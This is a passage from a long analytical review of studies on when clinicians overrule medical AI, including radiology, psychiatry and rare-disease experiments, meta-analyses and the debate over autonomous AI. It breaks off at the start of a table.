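Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so many probably assumed that it had. It would be reasonable to trust a validated classification over a few dozen outcomes. In an earlier version with members of the public, the same researchers did not describe the labels as coming from an AI, and the participants made the same mistake. This suggests that people defer to an official-looking classification whether or not a machine produced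 it, which fits the reply to Qazi and colleagues.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which bad advice with a convincing explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Doctors do not always accept wrong answers, and how often they do probably depends on how hard the case is and how plausible the error is.

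### Overruling right answers

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), an early study of psychiatric prescribing, found both failures in the same clinicians. The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Each clinician decided five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was right in eight.

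The AI would have scored 0.667 on its own. The clinicians scored 0.357 alone and 0.356 with its help. Correct recommendations raised their score to 0.384, though chance could explain that gain, and incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299. Because correct recommendations were twice as common as incorrect ones, the small gain and the larger loss cancelled out.

Most of the missed potential came from correct recommendations that clinicians overrode. Following a correct recommendation earned a full point, so an average of 0.384 means that clinicians followed at most 38% of them. Many of these overrides did limited harm because clinicians often had other reasonable drugs to choose from. Clinicians also could not learn how reliable the AI was, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model. Some participants may have been careless. Those who called themselves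 extremely familiar with machine learning followed only 5% of recommendations, about as many as they would have matched by picking one of the 24 drugs at random.

#### The radiologist experiment

Agarwal and colleagues examined the same failure with 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They estimated the probability that each possible finding was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up for it. Some X-rays came with probabilities from an AI called CheXpert, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. CheXpert used only the image.

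The experiment had three designs, each meant to cover a weakness of the others:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, with 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

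A finding counted as present if the probabilities given by five chest specialists at Mount Sinai averaged above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts, not with a biopsy or later illness. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer, yet their average accuracy did not improve. Only 48% of them did better with the AI than without it. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

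On average, the AI's gains and losses roughly offset each other. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its predicted probability was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources. They used log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. Their best-fitting model is

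final log-odds = 0.88 × the radiologist's own log-odds + 0.26 × the strength of the AI's evidence

Someone who combined the sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter. In the same model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight leads to wrong overrides. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 30% and recommends follow-up only above 50%. The AI then flags the scan because of something she has not noticed. Such a flag is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent, so her probability should rise to 79%. With the estimated weights it rises only to 46%, and she overrules a flag she should have accepted. Her estimate is still closer to the correct probability than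 it was before the flag, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI can never by itself make a radiologist worse off than having no AI.

A radiologist can make a worse decision if she treats her reading and the AI's as independent. Suppose 10% of all patients have the finding, and a faint shadow leads her to put this patient's probability at 45%. The AI gives 30%, which looks like evidence of disease compared with the 10% average. But she has already counted the shadow, and the AI usually gives a higher figure for patients with such a shadow. If, among these patients, a figure as low as 30% is half as likely in those with the finding as in those without it, the right probability is 29%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap instead raises her estimate to 54%, using the estimated weights, and recommends follow-up.

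At a 50% cut-off, her initial probability and the AI's both counted as "absent". Seeing the AI's number led her to overrule that answer, and trusting the number more would have moved her even further in the wrong direction. In the data, radiologists also raised their probabilities on average when the AI gave one between 20% and 60%, whereas correctly combining the two would have lowered them. In a 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 21.5% of readings. In those readings, their probabilities were about four percentage points further from the experts' standard with the AI than without it.

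The radiologists had training that covered the AI's published performance and 50 example cases, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. So neither distrust nor lack of effort explains the result very well. CheXpert dates from 2019, and radiologists might give more weight to a stronger system. But they would still have to judge how much of its evidence was new to them.

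### What could make overrides more selective

Clinicians would overrule the AI in the right cases if their confidence rose and fell with their chance of being right, but in the antidepressant study it did not. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was almost the same after wrong recommendations (3.62) as after right ones (3.65) or without the AI (3.67). Clinicians more familiar with machine learning were more confident but less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who gained, although experience clearly helped in the mammogram experiment.

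She could also learn where the AI tends to fail. General training seems to be a poor substitute, since the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course and the radiologists had seen 50 examples. A warning about language models in general gives a doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. She needs something closer to a list of the conditions, image types or patient groups in which this product has been wrong, and someone has to collect those errors first.

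The AI's developers could instead attach a reliability rating to each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

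That is encouraging, though the ratings came from three other language models rather than from ChatGPT's own confidence, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. Other models can probably spot an error a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer more easily than one ChatGPT made itself, because they may make the same mistakes. A favorable rating on a shared error would make physicians more likely to accept it. The overall score also doesn't show whether the ratings helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept right advice or both.

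The evidence that explanations help is weaker. In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored 0.397 when a right recommendation came with a list of the patient features behind it, about the same as with no explanation (0.394). When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians given the same kind of explanation scored 0.262, the lowest score in the study.

#### A lower override rate without any clinicians

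One result that differs widely from the others seems to favour transparency. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians overrode 73.9% of AI diagnoses with minimal transparency, 49.3% with moderate transparency and 14.9% with high transparency. The paper concludes that transparency and well-calibrated confidence can increase clinicians' acceptance.

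In this study, the researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce diagnoses from 6,689 old hospital records of cardiovascular patients and rate its own confidence and transparency. A formula then scored each diagnosis on its confidence, its length and its similarity to the diagnosis on record. An "override" was a score below a threshold, not a decision by a clinician.

The researchers set that threshold at 0.70 for low transparency, 0.65 for moderate and 0.55 for high, and also changed the weights. A diagnosis of suitable length with a confidence score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.53 if the model rates its transparency as low, 0.61 if moderate and 0.64 if high. The formula therefore overrides the same diagnosis at low or moderate transparency but accepts it at high transparency. The top category also combined high transparency with high confidence. Among diagnoses with a stated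 confidence of 80–89%, the override rate fell only from 55.4% to 42.3% between the lowest and highest transparency levels.

The study did not measure correctness either. Similarity to the recorded diagnosis is the only part of the formula that depends on whether the diagnosis is right, and it makes up 30% of the weight at the high level. A diagnosis with the maximum confidence score passes at that level even if its similarity is only 0.1. Yu and colleagues present the fall in the overall override rate from 87.6% to 33.3% as an improvement, but they achieved it by adjusting the weights and thresholds. A lower *r* raises accuracy only if most of the eliminated overrides were wrong, and these figures don't show whether they were. The researchers plan to compare the formula with physicians' actual overrides.

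### Liability, workload and loss of skill

Legal risk may also make clinicians overrule an AI less often. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports researchers' finding that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

Suppose a wrong override is twice as bad for a doctor as a wrong acceptance. On a yes/no question, she protects herself best by overruling the AI only when she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong, but she would be right most often if she overruled it whenever she thought that likelihood was above one half. If her probabilities are sound, most of the overrides she gives up between those two thresholds would have been right. The pressure to accept the AI's answer is probably strongest when she wants to dismiss a flag for disease, as with the thyroid nodule described earlier.

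Accepting an AI's advice also carries legal risk. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products cause injury (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). If such laws protected only doctors who followed the AI, doctors would have another reason not to overrule it.

Workload can raise or lower the override rate, *r*, depending on which choice is quicker. A hurried doctor can lower *r* by signing a report that the AI has already filled in, or raise it by dismissing a prescribing alert, without examining the AI's answer in either case. More time doesn't guarantee better checking. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The AI also didn't save time for Agarwal's radiologists, who took about 4% longer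 with it.

Months of using an AI may also change how well clinicians work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the endoscopists did lose skill, using the AI lowered *h*.

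A decline in clinicians' unaided accuracy would distort the usual test of augmentation. Suppose clinicians are 80% accurate before they start using an AI, and a year later they are 78% accurate with it and 75% without it. A hospital that tests them only at the end of the year will measure a three-point gain from the AI, although patients are getting less accurate diagnoses than before.

### Why *a*, *h* and *r* move together

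The formula *t* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh* + *κ* may give a wrong forecast for a new AI if only *a* is updated, because the other terms may change too. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, *a* was 0.85, *h* 0.80, *r* 0.14 and *κ* 0.027, and combined accuracy was 87%. If the hospital buys an AI that is 92% accurate and updates only *a*, it will expect a combined accuracy of 93%.

Now suppose the clinician is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones, and still overrules 53% of the AI's errors and 7% of its right answers. Her override rate falls to 10.8%, *κ* drops from +2.7 points to −0.9, and combined accuracy is 89.8%. The forecast was more than three points too high, and the hospital would do better to accept all of the AI's answers.

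Her behaviour would probably change as well. If she came to trust the new AI and overruled both its right and wrong answers half as often, accuracy would rise to 90.9%. If she relied on it so much that she lost skill, *h* would fall and she might catch a smaller share of its errors. Her own errors could also come to resemble the AI's. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments ended up with false beliefs about the drug, which they could have carried over to patients without any label. A hospital that replaces or updates its AI therefore has to measure *h*, *r* and *t* again with its own clinicians, once they have got used to the new system.

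## Whether clinicians with AI beat the better of the two on average

In most experiments, people working with an AI have done better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and none of the experiments used today's language models. Later clinical studies have mostly had similar results. In August 2026, four authors argued in *JAMA* that doctors who check an AI's work will soon make care worse.

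### What 106 experiments found

Every experiment in the review measured people alone, the AI alone and both together. The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the 370 results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. They did better than people alone, with a *g* of +0.64, which is a gain of 6.4 points under the same assumption.

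People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Both outcomes occurred in one experiment in the review, which used the same interface for both tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made.

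Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the split could arise without any difference in judgment. In Berger and colleagues' estimates, described earlier, people who receive advice that contradicts them adopt it 34% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. At those rates, and with independent errors, a person who is 75% accurate would reach 76.5% with a 70% accurate AI, which is better than either alone. If the two accuracies are swapped, the pair reaches 74.2%, which is worse than the AI alone. People who rarely change their minds end up close to their own accuracy, which does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI.

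Results also varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The type of task explains some of it. Tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most override decisions, had a *g* of −0.27, while tasks such as writing text or making images had a *g* of +0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

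Comparison with the better party is also slightly biased against the person and AI working together. If the two are equally good, whichever happens to score higher in an experiment becomes the standard, so luck raises it. This bias is largest where the two are close, so it cannot explain much of the loss where the AI was far ahead.

### Reviews of clinical studies

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other.

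Other evidence on when to show clinicians the AI's answer is mixed. Readers in the knee MRI and ECG experiments did better when they saw it from the start, but the trials described below found little or no overall advantage. Results can also differ between studies because the diseases, AI systems and readers differ.

Much of the newer research cannot test complementarity. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with and without a language model. Its first version pooled 15 studies and found a *g* of 0.20. An update reported in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and puts *g* at 0.22 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27). This is good evidence of a small augmentation effect. But the analysis does not compare the physicians with the language model working alone,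 so the same *g* could come from physicians who improved on the model or from physicians who overruled most of its better answers.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 clinical studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for human-AI teams. However, the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' health. A hospital that reads about a benefit therefore needs to check what the researchers compared the team with.

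### Studies that tested clinicians, AI and both

Several more recent studies include all three comparisons, and two of them concern prostate cancer on MRI. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists read 75 scans and used biopsy results as the ground truth. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had 61 readers in 17 countries each read 60 scans with and without AI, four weeks apart. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a reader rates a random patient with cancer as more suspicious than a random patient without it.

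Three trials used written cases and language models. *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave physicians an hour for up to six cases, with or without access to GPT-4. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 clinicians the same cases and a customised GPT-4. The ALLIANCE trial, described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the EU, with 82 physicians and three rheumatology cases.

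| Study | Measure | Clinicians without the AI | AI alone | Clinicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Accuracy | 63.2% | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| Twilt and colleagues | AUROC | 0.882 | 0.947 | 0.916 |
| Goh and colleagues | Median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | Mean score | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| ALLIANCE | First-choice diagnosis right | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

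None of the five shows complementarity, but in Chen's first experiment and Everett's trial, the gap between the team and the AI was small enough to be due to chance.

#### Which overrides did the damage

Chen and colleagues published enough detail to apply the accounting from earlier sections. In the first experiment, each radiologist gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decision differed from the AI's answer in 147 of 600 readings and was right in 64 of those. That gives an override rate of 24.5%, an override precision of 43.5%, a net loss of 3.2 points relative to the AI and a *κ* of −1.7 points. The results for the knee MRI data were almost the same.

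At least 30 days later, the researchers told each radiologist their own accuracy, the AI's, and that of the two together. The radiologists then read 100 scans, half of them new, with the AI's answer visible from the start. They overruled it in 173 of 800 readings and were right in only 61, which left them 6.4 points less accurate than the AI. This gap was wider than in the first experiment, mostly because of the new scans, on which the AI was 82% accurate. On the 50 repeated scans, the radiologists scored 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first experiment and 70.0% for the AI. So neither the feedback nor seeing the AI's answer from the start helped. The radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first experiment and 2.1 after the second.

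Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to radiologists relying on the AI too little. They add that radiologists tend to be cautious and prefer to send a suspicious case for biopsy. Separating the overrides by direction makes it possible to check how far caution explains the loss:

| Override | First experiment: right / wrong | Second experiment: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From "no cancer" to "cancer" | 16 / 63 | 15 / 86 |
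| From "cancer" to "no cancer" | 48 / 20 | 46 / 26 |

The radiologists' loss of accuracy can't be justified as caution, because they detected cancer less often than the AI did in both experiments. Their overrides to "cancer" look cautious, since they accepted many false alarms to catch a few cancers, but they also dismissed cancers that the AI had flagged. In the first experiment, they caught 16 that the AI had missed and dismissed 20 that it had found, so they detected cancer in four fewer readings than the AI did. They also raised 15 more false alarms. In the second experiment, they made 11 fewer detections and raised 40 more false alarms.

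The table also suggests that these radiologists could recognize some of the AI's false alarms. If they had overruled only its "cancer" answers, accuracy would have been 74.0% in the first experiment and 78.5% in the second, above the AI both times. This rule comes from looking at the results afterwards, and half of the second experiment's scans had already appeared in the first. The rule would also have left every cancer the AI missed uncorrected, which few hospitals would accept for the sake of accuracy.

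#### Who gains and who contributes

In Twilt's study, AI assistance raised the AUROC by 0.053 for less experienced readers and by 0.018 for experts, who had each read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read over 200 a year. The colorectal study described earlier found the same pattern. A less accurate reader has more to gain from an accurate AI, so trials with many junior doctors will tend to report larger augmentation.

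Complementarity won't necessarily be greater among less experienced clinicians. To raise accuracy above the AI's, a clinician must correct its errors, and in the mammogram experiment the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many as the beginners. A hospital that wants to improve its weakest readings should give the AI to its junior doctors, but it will probably need its experts to improve on the AI.

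#### How much the design of the system matters

In Goh's trial, GPT-4 scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. This gap is weaker evidence against clinician review than it looks, because it does not measure how often the physicians overruled good advice. They had to prompt GPT-4 themselves, and some may have done it badly, so they may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

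Everett and colleagues tested this explanation with a system that analysed each case itself, compared its conclusions with the clinician's and commented on the differences. The gap shrank to between two and five points, although the AI alone performed about as well as in the earlier trial. One trial reports medians and the other means, but that cannot account for most of the change. Better design seems to have brought clinicians close to the AI's level but not above it.

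Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored three points higher overall than those who saw it second, a difference that chance could explain. They scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, which was statistically significant. The AI tended to repeat the clinician's ideas when it went second. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that has already seen the clinician's answer is a less independent check, and the two are more likely to share an error.

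The physicians in the ALLIANCE trial seem to have had the opposite problem from the prostate radiologists. Exploratory analyses suggested that they often relied on the software too much and seldom too little. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that their first-choice diagnosis was right in 22.2% of cases before they used the software and 33.3% afterwards. The control group, who used their normal resources, improved just as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, so the 11-point gain isn't evidence that the software helped.

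The software cut the time per case from 206 seconds to 94. It also raised physicians' average confidence from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. The study used only three cases, so the accuracy figures depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence of how specialists would do with the usual mix of clinic patients.

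### The argument for AI without clinician review

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. Having doctors correct its errors would then, they write, be "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, cognitive medical tasks by 2030.

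Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the studies cited as evidence that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internists who reviewed 302 of them. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

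They base the claim about teams on Vaccaro's split between tasks where people were better and tasks where AI was better, on Liu's review and on the GPT-4 trial. They attribute the pattern to doctors' distrust of algorithms (found in about 75% of studies on the subject and strongest among experts) and to the skill doctors lose as they come to depend on AI. They also cite chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human–computer teams by 2017.

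#### Caveats and financial interests

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies still found doctors equal to or better than AI, including on cases with atypical features. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they also make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. The exception is awkward for their argument because the AI outperformed the average reader in both prostate MRI studies, and some of the most detailed evidence that clinicians overrule too many of the AI's right answers comes from radiology.

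Two of the *JAMA* article's four authors have a financial stake in medical AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla describes investing in a primary-care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. He therefore has a stake in the kind of hybrid care that the *JAMA* article predicts AI will surpass.

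These interests are a reason to look closely at how the article selects evidence. According to epocrates, the article dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet Vaccaro's experiments are at least as old. Treating the two differently could be justified if doctors' habits change more slowly than AI models do, but the two GPT-4 trials suggest that those habits also depend on how a system presents its answers.

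#### The professional bodies' position

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist physicians. The American College of Physicians says that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that keeps physicians responsible for weighing evidence, risks and each patient's preferences.

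In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied to the *JAMA* article that physicians have to be in the loop. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is by itself the practice of medicine. These are reasonable objections to replacing doctors altogether, but they don't address the narrower claim that letting a doctor overrule an AI's diagnosis may make the diagnosis less accurate. A physician could explain the options and help a patient choose between them without being able to change the AI's reading of a scan.

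Other doctors object to the evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven", because the studies did not test real-world medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that better performance on separate tasks need not improve health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That trial tested AI as support for clinicians, so its result is as much a reason for caution about hybrid care as about AI working alone.

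#### Testing the argument against the formula

Emanuel gave the simplest version of the argument in an interview (Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026). If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find its mistakes. The accounting identity supports him. On yes/no questions, a clinician who overrules such an AI more than twice in 1,000 cases must lower accuracy.

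The systems in his evidence are much less accurate than that, and the less accurate a system is, the less reliable a doctor's overrides need to be to improve on it. At 60%, o3's score on the complex cases, a doctor will improve on it if she corrects its errors at more than 1.5 times the rate at which she spoils its right answers. The main obstacle is that doctors seldom get these cases right themselves. If their errors were independent of o3's, they would be right in only about 16% of the cases it got wrong, so choosing perfectly between the two answers would raise accuracy from 60% to about 66%. How much of that gain doctors could achieve depends on what they could learn from the patient that the written case leaves out.

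Most of the cited studies compare AI alone with doctors alone. They estimate *a* and *h* but do not show which of the AI's answers doctors would overrule. As the invented 1,000-case example showed, doctors' review does not necessarily do harm just because the AI is more accurate than they are.

Much depends on what "consistently" means. If an AI is at least as good as the doctor on every type of case she can distinguish, she has no reason to prefer her own answer, and Donahue and colleagues' result rules out a gain from choosing between them. But an AI that is better in every published study may still be worse on a type of case the doctor can recognise, such as patients who have told her something missing from their records. The studies behind the *JAMA* argument mostly give doctors and AI the same written information, which removes one of the best reasons to overrule the AI.

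Real teams have also beaten AIs that were more accurate than clinicians alone. In the ECG experiment described earlier, readers who saw the AI's answer first were 12 points more accurate than the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), pathologists assisted by an AI had a higher median performance than unassisted pathologists or the AI alone. These systems are older or simulated, and more accurate ones leave clinicians fewer errors to correct. Still, the results show that the average loss of 0.54 that Vaccaro found where AI was better does not occur in every task. A hospital considering removing clinician review needs to compare *t* with *a* for its own AI, on its own patients.

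## Rare, atypical and difficult cases

Clinicians who lower an AI's average accuracy by overruling it may still correct its errors on unusual cases. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep clinician review for a small number of patients, if clinicians are more accurate than the AI on those patients and don't replace too many of its correct answers with wrong ones on everyone else. Whether they can do this depends on what makes a case unusual.

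### Four kinds of edge case

An edge case is rare, atypical, unlike the AI's training data, or decided by facts that nobody gave the AI.

Most doctors will never see a patient with Liddle syndrome, a rare inherited form of high blood pressure, but a language model trained on medical literature has probably processed many descriptions of it. The AI is likely to do better than a general doctor on such cases, though perhaps not better than a specialist who sees these patients regularly.

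In an atypical presentation, the disease may be common but the symptoms aren't the usual ones, as when someone has a heart attack without chest pain. Doctors and AI systems both learn mainly from typical patients, so either may miss it, but a doctor who examines the patient has some chance of noticing that something is wrong.

A case can be unlike the AI's training data and still be routine for the clinician. If developers trained an AI only on adults' X-rays, it may do badly on children's, which a paediatric radiologist reads every day. She has the advantage, but she needs to know what the developers left out, and the AI may give her no warning.

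Meehl's broken leg is the standard example of a decisive fact missing from the formula's inputs. A doctor choosing an antibiotic may likewise know something about the patient that isn't in the record. The clinician's advantage is clearest in such cases, but it disappears once someone enters the fact into the system.

One patient can present several of these problems at once. A woman with a rare disease might mention a family history that nobody has written down, in which case the AI has more information about the disease but lacks some of what the doctor knows about her.

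### An example with 2,000 cases

Suppose an AI answers 2,000 yes/no questions, 100 of which are edge cases, and clinicians can overrule its answers. The AI is right on 60% of the edge cases and 95% of the ordinary ones.

| | Edge cases | Ordinary cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| AI right | 60 | 1,805 | 1,865 |
| AI errors that clinicians correct | 25 | 19 | 44 |
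| Right answers that clinicians spoil | 5 | 54 | 59 |
| Final decision right | 80 | 1,770 | 1,850 |

The clinicians raise accuracy on edge cases from 60% to 80%, but overall accuracy falls from 93.25% to 92.5% because they also change 54 right answers on ordinary cases to wrong ones. If they changed only 18, overall accuracy would rise to 94.3%. If they changed 39, it would stay at 93.25%.

These clinicians are hardly better at spotting errors on edge cases than on ordinary ones. They are 7.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one on edge cases, and 6.7 times as likely on ordinary cases. To raise accuracy, this ratio must exceed 1.5 where the AI is 60% accurate, and 19 where it is 95% accurate. Their overrides help on edge cases mainly because the AI makes so many errors there.

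The overall result also depends on how common edge cases are. With the same rates of correcting and spoiling, overrides raise accuracy once edge cases make up more than about 8.4% of cases. At a referral hospital where they make up 20%, overrides would add 2.5 percentage points. In a study of only edge cases, the gain would be 20 percentage points, which would be a poor guide to the effect in a general clinic.

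The clinicians' overrides add a net 20 right decisions on edge cases but lose a net 35 on ordinary ones. A hospital might still accept the lower overall accuracy, because the overrides are worthwhile if an edge-case error is more than 1.75 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

Overruling the AI only on edge cases would give 94.25% accuracy without any such exchange. But clinicians would have to recognise those cases beforehand, and a patient with a rare disease often looks like someone with a common one until a doctor makes the diagnosis.

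### Rare diseases

Most of the evidence on rare diseases comes from tests of assistance, which measure whether physicians do better with an AI than without it. A test of overriding compares physicians' final decisions with the AI's answers. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a test of assistance, but it also includes enough detail to count overrides.

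PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis, was tested on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Its main diagnosis was right in 57.3% of them, compared with 65.9% for a senior specialist, 34.6% for junior specialists and 23.4% for residents. The senior specialist's lead over PULSE was seven cases and could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues conclude that PULSE stayed fairly accurate as diseases became rarer, while less experienced physicians did not. The evidence for this contrast is weak. With each step to a rarer band of diseases, the odds of a correct diagnosis fell by 31% for junior specialists and 22% for PULSE. PULSE's decline was not statistically significant, but it gave only one main diagnosis per case, so the study had far less data to detect one.

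Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then saw PULSE's output and answered again. Each of them corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. Their gains varied with how common the disease was:

- For diseases with an incidence of 0.01% to 1%, accuracy rose by 10 to 35 percentage points.
- For diseases with an incidence of 0.001% to 0.01%, all five also improved.
- For diseases rarer than that, all five ended up between 46.7% and 50.0%, whereas junior specialists working alone had averaged 25.6%.

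#### How often PULSE misled them

The misleading rate is the share of right first diagnoses that a physician gives up for wrong ones. Huang and colleagues plot it on a graph and describe such switches as rare, but their other figures suggest otherwise. Working alone, the most experienced junior specialist was right in 38 of the 82 cases. Correcting at least 35.4% of the other 44 would have brought the total to 54 or more if no right diagnoses were lost. Yet none of the five was right in more than 46 cases after seeing PULSE's output, so this specialist must have given up at least eight of the 38 right diagnoses, or about one in five.

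Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start. PULSE was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35, and the published percentages convert into these ranges for individual physicians:

| | Answered first, then saw PULSE | Saw PULSE from the start |
|---|---|---|
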